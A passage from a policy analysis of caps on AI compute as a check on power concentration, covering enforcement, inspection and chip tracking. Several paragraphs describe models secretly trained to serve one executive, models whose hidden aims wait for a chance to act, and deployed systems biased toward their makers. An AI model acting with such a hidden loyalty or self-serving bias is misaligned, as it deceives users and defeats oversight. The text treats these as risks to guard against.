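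The concern about one actor accumulating power is also about relative advantage. An organization with 500,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 3 percent of the 15 million in the world at the start of 2026. It would have an overwhelming lead if nobody else had more than 10,000, but no lead if 29 others also had 500,000. A cap set as a share of the world's compute therefore addresses this concern better than a fixed amount. Even so, the other holders would find it hard to combine against an organization at the limit if their chips were busy with other work.

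It helps that control of compute is less concentrated among AI developers than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the top laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, but that OpenAI and Anthropic could change this within a few years.

### Gaining power within an entity cap

Stead and Hobbs distinguish unequal access to AI models from unequal access to the hardware that runs them. An entity cap limits only access to hardware, so an actor can gain power in other ways without exceeding the cap.

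**Sole access to the best model** may matter more than having more copies. Suppose two companies each hold 500,000 H100-equivalents, and one has a model that finds security flaws nobody else can. A hundred copies might be enough to break into its rival's systems. Forethought expects such a gap to open most easily after AI takes over AI research, or if executives or officials keep the strongest models to themselves on security grounds. It proposes sharing dangerous abilities with several trusted actors, such as auditors and legislators from more than one political party, and letting them monitor how the owner uses those abilities.

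**Secret loyalties** would let one actor benefit from other people's chips. If a developer secretly trained a model to serve its chief executive, and 30 other organizations at the cap each ran it on their own hardware, they could run about 1.4 billion copies at R1's speed. None of these copies would count towards the developer's allowance if the law assigned chips to whoever owned or controlled them. Researchers have already built models whose aims stay hidden until there is a chance to act on them. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but expects this to become easier once AI systems do the training.

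*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some AI systems people already use play down controversies about the companies that made them. This could be unintentional, and it falls far short of a plot. But if millions of people relied on such a system for news or political advice, even a slight bias could help its maker, and a limit on the maker's chips would make no difference.

Control of the state can matter more than control of chips. A military might buy autonomous weapons that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. Forethought describes this as one way a leader could end up with an army that obeys illegal orders. The computers involved could be small. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians might lose control of military AI, argues that even a small inference cluster can have constitutional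 importance if it combines intelligence reports or checks that commands are authentic. By this reasoning, a cluster's importance depends on how critical it is and how easily the state could replace it.

**Several organizations may act together**, each within its own allowance. Three companies at the cap could run 145 million copies between them. A law could count their compute together if they pooled it, but they might not need to pool it. Each could use its own chips to help the same candidate win an election, or all three could threaten to withdraw their services from the same government. Regulators would have to prove an agreement between the companies, as they do when they accuse competitors of fixing prices.

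**A government may exempt itself from the cap**, which could be worse than having no cap. If every company had to stay below 500,000 H100-equivalents while a government agency held 5 million, the agency would have at least ten times as much compute as any domestic rival. Forethought considers a single centralized project especially dangerous because nobody outside it would have comparable AI to check its models for hidden loyalties. A cap meant to prevent a coup would therefore have to cover the state's own compute, or at least divide it among agencies that answer to different people.

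An entity cap is thus neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent a seizure of power, but it does make it harder to seize power by having far more AI labor than anyone else. It also makes gradual economic dominance harder, since a company needs a great many chips to sell most of the world's AI services.

### What a run cap does to the gap between companies

A run cap can limit how much better the leader's model is, although it doesn't limit the number of copies. Suppose one company has 1.74 million H100-equivalents and another has a tenth as many. In 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the larger could complete a run of 5.4 × 10^27 operations, and the smaller could complete one of 5.4 × 10^26. Under a cap of 10^26, both would have to stop at the same point. The larger company could still run ten times as many copies and do ten times as many experiments, but it could no longer use its extra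 chips to train a model too large for anyone else to train.

This effect depends on when the cap starts. If it applies only to new models, companies that have already trained larger ones keep them. By the estimates given earlier, training GPT-4.5 took between 12 and 56 times as many operations as a cap of 10^25 would allow. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, a newcomer that obeyed the cap would need between 2.3 and 3.7 years of progress to match GPT-4.5.

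The MIRI draft would make such a lead more durable, because its ban on research is meant to stop the progress that might let a newcomer catch up. Newcomers could still use the capable models that anyone can download, but a company with a much stronger closed model might face no new competitor while the treaty lasted. Between countries, the draft would instead reduce a lead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among their plan's drawbacks.

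A government could reduce the advantage of early developers by requiring them to sell access, on equal terms, to models above the cap. It could also ban the use of those models, though that would take away services many customers already rely on.

### More developers and a faster race

An entity cap would probably increase the number of strong AI developers. With a limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents each, at least 30 organizations would have to share the compute that existed at the start of 2026. Many would be cloud companies, manufacturers or banks that don't want to train frontier models. But if OpenAI had to give up 1.24 million H100-equivalents, those could equip two more developers up to the limit.

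More competition could lead developers to take greater risks. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a sole developer would have less reason to neglect safety because it would have no rivals, and that the risk of misuse would fall if only one actor had dangerous abilities. With more developers, regulators would have more laboratories to inspect, and thieves would have more places to steal a model from. Each developer would also be more tempted to skip a test if several others were only weeks behind.

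However, Forethought argues that if several projects have AI of similar strength, each can monitor the others' systems in important settings, which limits the harm that one secretly loyal model can do. 80,000 Hours adds that competition to become the sole developer could itself be reckless, because the losers would have so much at stake. It concludes that the overall effect of concentration on other AI risks is unclear.

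The answer probably depends on how low the cap is. A cap that leaves 30 organizations able to train the most dangerous models adds competitors without slowing any of them much. If the cap is low enough to slow them all, or if a run cap stops each at the same level, additional developers are less worrying. People who fear loss of control more than tyranny will want such a limit in place before they agree to break up the leading developers.

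### The power of the enforcer

Whoever enforces a cap gains power over everyone who needs compute. A hostile official could count a company's rented chips toward its cap but overlook a political ally's. As 80,000 Hours points out, stronger oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

The technical systems behind a cap also create ways for one actor to gain power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that whoever keeps the records may become the only source of facts the state can't verify, and that whoever enforces the limits could block a disputed command. For example, a private contractor that ran the software for switching off chips over the limit might be able to disable a ministry's computers during a crisis, or quietly leave a favored customer out of the count.

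Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could misuse parts of their treaty, which would centralize AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers. They argue that the present course is much more dangerous, because if a private company built a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. To guard against misuse of the treaty, they suggest international controls, narrow legal powers and transparency.

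That reply is persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon and that a treaty could prevent it. To someone who doubts either, the treaty looks like a certain increase in state power in exchange for protection against a speculative danger. The safeguards might also fail when they were most needed. The draft would gather chips into declared facilities, and Scher and colleagues accept that a country that broke the agreement might be able to use its chips before others could stop it. A leader planning a coup would also find these facilities easier to seize than chips scattered among thousands of owners.

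The caps differ in how much citizens must trust the enforcer. An agency enforcing an entity cap with a fixed limit needs sales records and cloud contracts but has no reason to read anyone's code. Inspectors enforcing the MIRI draft's rules on training would review code and data and interview researchers, which gives them far more opportunity for abuse. An allocation cap falls in between, because auditors have to learn what a company's projects are for.

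Dividing the work would reduce the danger. One body could count the chips, the legislature could set the limit, and courts could hear appeals before anyone lost access to compute. Forethought recommends a similar division for any centralized AI project, with oversight by legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries. Dividing the work would also slow enforcement, which matters more for a training run that could finish in weeks than for a company's gradual growth.

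### Separating cloud companies from model companies

Governments could also restrict which businesses a company may combine. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a Vanderbilt University policy brief by Sitaraman and Narechania, calls this structural separation. Under the proposal, cloud companies would sell computing capacity to any customer, much as a utility sells electricity, and would not compete with their customers by developing models.

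Separating the ownership of cloud companies and model developers is meant to stop a cloud company from using its control of chips to win in the market for models. A company that owns both can give its own developers the best chips, charge their rivals more, or refuse to serve those rivals. Sitaraman and Narechania give the example of Microsoft's cloud service, which could favor OpenAI because Microsoft has a financial stake in it. Separation would remove this motive, though a cloud company could still favor a developer that was its largest customer.

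*Corporate Power*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, lists several ways the law could keep AI-related businesses separate. It could bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models, force the largest technology firms to sell their cloud businesses, stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, or keep model companies out of other AI-related markets. The last option most directly addresses the fear that one company will use its AI workers to take over industry after industry. An entity cap would slow such an expansion but not forbid it.

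Separation is easier to administer than a cap in one respect, because regulators would only have to determine whether a company operates in the forbidden line of business, without counting its chips or converting them into H100-equivalents. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a cloud company that trains a model only to manage its own data centers.

Separation does not limit size, however. If Google's cloud business and Google DeepMind became different companies, the cloud business could own as many chips as before, and the laboratory could rent as many as it could afford. OpenAI, as a tenant, could keep running 168 million copies and rent more chips.

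Separating AI developers from cloud companies would let a cloud company cut off a developer that tried to use its AI workers to seize power. A developer that owned its data centers would have no such supplier to worry about. The cloud company would need to notice the misuse and be willing to lose a major customer. It could also abuse this power by cutting off a developer, or a government, that had done nothing wrong.

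Sitaraman and Narechania also discuss milder rules. Nondiscrimination rules would let a company keep both businesses but require it to treat outside customers the same as its own developers, with public and uniform prices. Regulators would have to monitor the company's conduct continually, which is why they consider separation easier to enforce. Equal prices would not stop the richest developer from renting most of the chips. A government-run public cloud would give universities and small companies an alternative to the large providers, but it would also increase the compute the state controls.

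One argument against breaking up AI companies is that the industry may already be working well. Goldstein and Salib (2026), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online companion, describe it as highly innovative despite having only a few companies, and argue that a bit of market power might be good. This is a reasonable objection to a breakup meant to lower prices or speed up innovation, but a weaker one to a breakup meant to prevent a seizure of power, since a company can serve its customers well and still become too powerful for anyone to control.

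## How the caps work together and what inspectors must see

A government worried about both dangers could adopt several caps at once, though the caps can also overlap or get in each other's way.

### One company under three caps

Suppose a company controls 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and keeps them busy all year at 40 percent of peak speed. The numbers in this example are illustrative, but the size is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory was using 996,000 at the end of 2025. In a year the company can perform

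1,000,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP

A run cap of 10^27 FLOP would still allow about twelve maximum-size runs a year. If the company put all its chips on one run at a time, it would finish one every 29 days.

A facility cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100s, would make the company spread its chips over ten sites. If the sites could not train together, each would need about 290 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP. All ten could work at the same time, so the company would still average about twelve such runs a year and would only wait longer for the first results.

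An entity cap of 100,000 chips would cut the company's compute by nine-tenths. The remaining chips could complete one training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days.

| Caps in force | Chips | Sites needed | Time to the first run of 10^27 | Such runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap | 1,000,000 | 1 | 29 days | About 12 |
| Run and facility caps | 1,000,000 | 10 | 290 days | About 12 |
| Run, facility and entity caps | 100,000 | 1 | 290 days | About 1 |

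Once the entity cap applies, the facility cap makes no difference to this company, because 100,000 chips fit in one permitted site. The run cap still matters, because without it the company could continue a single run for two years and reach 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to avoid training runs longer than about nine months, so commercial developers might not want to do this, but a government or a very patient company might accept the delay.

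A run cap limits the size of each training run, but not how many runs a site can complete. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs as large as GPT-4's every month. A cap just above the size of GPT-4's run would permit all of them.

The facility cap in the example is strict by current standards. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and the record size has doubled every seven months. At that pace, it would grow more than tenfold in two years.

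### A limit on chips is also a limit on runs

The example follows a general rule. If an organization has N chips with a peak speed of H each, and uses them at utilization U for a period t, then no run it completes in that period can be larger than

N × H × U × t

An entity cap limits the product of N and H, and U can never exceed 1, so the cap also limits how large a run can be over any fixed period. With 100,000 H100s, the largest possible one-year run is 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP at perfect 16-bit utilization, or 1.2 × 10^27 at 40 percent.

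A run cap, however, implies no limit on chips, because it limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. The company with a million chips can obey a cap of 10^27 by dividing its yearly compute into at least 13 runs. A company with ten million chips would need about 125.

The implied limit on runs has two weaknesses. It grows with the length of the period, so it delays a very large run but doesn't forbid it. It also holds only if one organization does all the training. Two organizations at the cap could train a model together and reach twice the total, unless the law counted them as one.

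Using an entity cap in place of a low run cap would also restrict organizations that only want to run existing models. To keep every organization from completing a run of 10^24 FLOP within a year, a government would have to limit each to about 80 H100s, including hospitals, universities and banks that don't plan to train models. A run cap of 10^24 FLOP would let them hold as many chips as they liked.

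### How proposals combine the caps

The MIRI draft treaty limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100s so that a prohibited run on them would be "infeasibly slow", in the words of Scher and colleagues. Inspectors can then focus on the larger clusters, which owners must declare.

Other proposals also pair a total with a speed. Dividing the total by the speed gives the time a cluster at the speed limit would need to reach the total. The thresholds below come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, and the times assume full use in 16-bit arithmetic.

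| Proposal and tier | Total, in FLOP | Speed of one cluster | Time to reach the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10^22 | 16 H100s | 7 days |
| Scher and colleagues, hard cap | 10^24 | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 10^25 | 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, hard cap | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 116 days |
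| Aguirre, hard cap | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 116 days |

If a cluster running at the speed limit would take a long time to reach the run cap, the speed limit also covers most of the runs that the run cap would cover. Under the plan by Miotti and colleagues, a cluster too slow to need a licence would take more than three years to reach the total at which a run needs one, so regulators who watched only the faster clusters would miss very little. Under Aguirre's figures, a cluster at the speed limit would reach the run cap in 116 days. Leading models are usually trained for about that long, so regulators would have to check totals and speeds separately.

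In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) intends the cap on total compute to keep models from becoming too powerful and the speed limit to keep them from operating too quickly. The speed limit applies to a model's outputs, so the two caps together regulate the model during and after training.

Aguirre's method of counting also closes a gap in the other proposals. The total for an output includes every computation that could have changed it, such as training a teacher model or generating synthetic data. The count goes back through earlier models until it reaches a point where a person significantly changed the input. In the chain of five models described earlier, each trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the last would have a total of about 4.5 × 10^25. Aguirre leaves out trial models that people reject on their own judgment. A regulator would need records of each model's ancestry, sometimes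 from one company to another.

The remote "governor" in Aguirre's plan would collect such figures from the chips without access to the data or the model. Permission to continue could require signatures from several governors, so no government or company could grant or refuse it alone.

The MIRI draft adds a limit on the world's supply of chips. Its executive council may restrict annual production so that no country can build up a large stock, withdraw from the treaty and quickly train a superintelligence. By the same arithmetic as in the example, a country with a million H100s could finish a run of 10^27 operations within 29 days of withdrawing, while one with 100,000 would need about 290 days. A run cap would not change these times, because a country that has left the treaty no longer obeys the cap. A limit on chips would still slow that country down, which gives other countries more time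 to respond.

### Where the caps conflict

An entity cap can increase the number of sites inspectors must watch. If no organization could hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, at least 150 organizations would have to share the 15 million that existed at the start of 2026. Inspectors would have at least 150 data centers to visit if each organization built one, or at least 1,500 if each built ten smaller ones. For comparison, Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

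The MIRI draft requires countries to consolidate their chips, whereas a cap on each organization tends to spread them out. The two rules are compatible if many organizations rent space in the same buildings. But then a facility cap based on a building's address would forbid the large shared sites that make inspection practical.

A strict facility cap can also make sites harder to find. Under the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s that Miotti and colleagues propose, housing 15 million H100s would take about 1,500 sites, each drawing roughly 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, for all purposes. Satellites can reliably detect data centers only down to about 10 megawatts. Newer chips reach the same speed with less power, so many of the permitted sites would be below that threshold.

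A facility cap also makes a run cap harder to enforce, because a developer that may not build one large site has a stronger reason to train across several. If ten sites contributed equally to a run of 10^27 FLOP, the records at each would show only 10^26, and inspectors would have to add up all ten to see the run's true size. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt run across many sites could reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. A cap of 10^27 would forbid that run, but inspectors would see its full size only by adding up the work at every site.

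Combining caps also gives inspectors more access. An agency enforcing all three would see a company's research, buildings and contracts, which increases the danger that officials misuse their position.

### What inspectors would have to observe

Each cap depends on a different set of facts. The table also gives ratings from Ansari (2026), who reviewed 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and judged how close each is to practical use.

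| Cap | What inspectors must establish | Main evidence | Readiness of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap | What the chips computed, and which jobs belong to the same model | Job logs, code, training data, repeated samples of the work | Software can classify jobs if operators cooperate, but meters on chips still need research |
| Facility cap | How many chips a site has and how they connect | Site visits, inventories, cables, power use | Power monitoring works for rough detection |
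| Entity cap | Who owns, controls or rents the chips | Sales records, cloud contracts, company registers | Billing records exist now, and identity checks could follow soon |

#### Workloads

A run cap requires the most intrusive inspections because compliance depends on what the chips compute, which can differ between two identical buildings. The MIRI draft would allow inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors would repeat some of them to check that the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

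These powers have precedents. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes similar access to AI laboratories. Inspectors would work beside the staff, question them about their projects and use AI agents to search company data for possible violations. The article argues that this would make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed.

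Automatic classification is less certain. Ansari reports that software distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Researchers have not systematically tested such software against operators who try to mislead it, and a run cap would give some operators a reason to try.

Inspectors can rule out a prohibited run without identifying every job. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator records what its chips did and inspectors verify enough of the records that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 700 million H100-hours. The company with a million chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to verify 92 percent of them to rule out such a run.

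| Run cap, in FLOP | Share to verify, with 1,000,000 H100s | Share to verify, with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 92% | 20% |
| 10^26 | 99.2% | 92% |
| 10^25 | 99.92% | 99.2% |
| 10^24 | 99.992% | 99.92% |

An entity cap makes a high run cap much easier to enforce. With a tenth of the chips, the company has so little spare capacity that inspectors can leave most of its work unexamined. Under a run cap of 10^24, however, they would have to check almost everything at either company. The audits of company logs that Larsen and Dean propose, with an error of about 6 percent, would be precise enough for a cap of 10^27 at the larger company and 10^26 at the smaller one, but not for lower caps. Inspectors would also have to verify more if a developer used its chips more efficiently. At full utilization, a cap of 10^27 would require them to verify 97 percent of the work at the larger company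 instead of 92, and 68 percent at the smaller one instead of 20.

Meters built into the chips could eventually replace much of this work. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but NVIDIA designed them to find software faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, with special verification equipment in data centers, governments could verify rules on AI there within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, a run cap would depend heavily on inspectors' access to people, code and machines.

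#### Buildings and networks

For a facility cap, inspectors mostly count chips and check cables. The MIRI draft has no such cap, but its inventory rules would suit one. Owners must list the type, number and location of their chips, with serial numbers where available, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

Power use helps inspectors check these inventories, although they cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. This matters less for a facility cap than for a run cap, because a facility cap limits computing speed whatever the chips are computing. It would matter for a facility cap too if the law treated several sites as one facility only while they trained the same model.

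#### Ownership and contracts

An entity cap requires much less technical inspection but more legal and financial work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that some data centers listed under one company partly belong to developers or outside investors. For example, Meta's planned Hyperion site will have several owners, so an inspector would need the joint-venture agreement to know how many of the site's chips to count as Meta's.

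Contracts can also make a developer's total compute ambiguous. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models in its own products, and OpenAI did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI had to decide whether to count such compute toward the developer's total, and says the choice could change that total by around 10 to 25 percent. A company at 90 percent of an entity cap could therefore be within the cap or over it, depending on whether the rules count this compute.

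Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But one provider's records do not show what a customer owns or rents elsewhere. A regulator would have to collect records from every large provider and match customers across them.

### Finding chips that nobody has declared

All these inspections depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known sites and finding undeclared ones. They ask which task fails first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

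Proponents of compute caps expect chip tracking to remain workable because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants involved.

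Monitoring known sites also remains workable, since inspectors watch each chip whatever the limit. A lower limit covers more sites and costs more, but in the worst case inspectors can have the power cut off.

Finding undeclared sites fails first. Smaller sites leave fewer traces, and there are many more ordinary buildings of similar size to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much public information already reveals:

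- There are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.
- Researchers have traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them.
- They have located 15 percent, about 3 million, in cataloged facilities.

The total appears to be in H100-equivalents and to include chips not yet running. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives similar figures of 20 million sold and about 16 million in operation at the end of 2025.

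Public sources thus contain much more information about who owns chips than about where they are, which is an advantage for an entity cap. The comparison exaggerates the gap, however, because Epoch AI's catalog covers only large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies and the rest to smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

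Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the study behind this figure, a program that examined satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

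A missed site matters more under a lower cap. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, about 290 days to reach 10^26, a month to reach 10^25 and three days to reach 10^24. Satellites could therefore provide much of the evidence needed to enforce a cap of 10^27, but a cap of 10^24 would require other evidence, such as sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

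Such mistakes matter less under an entity cap. For a company limited to 500,000 chips, an undeclared site with 10,000 would add only 2 percent to its holdings and hardly change its power over others. The same site could, however, break the MIRI draft's run cap more than a hundred times a year.

Two of the four proposals with hard run caps, Aguirre's and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no measure for finding undeclared sites, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's classification. One defense of this omission is that new chips will soon far outnumber existing ones, so governments need only control production. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A given set of old chips can train the same model however many other chips exist.

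Good tracking would at least keep the number of undeclared chips from growing. If every new chip went to a declared site, governments would need only one thorough search, when the agreement began. AI chips typically last only a few years, so any that the search missed would gradually wear out.
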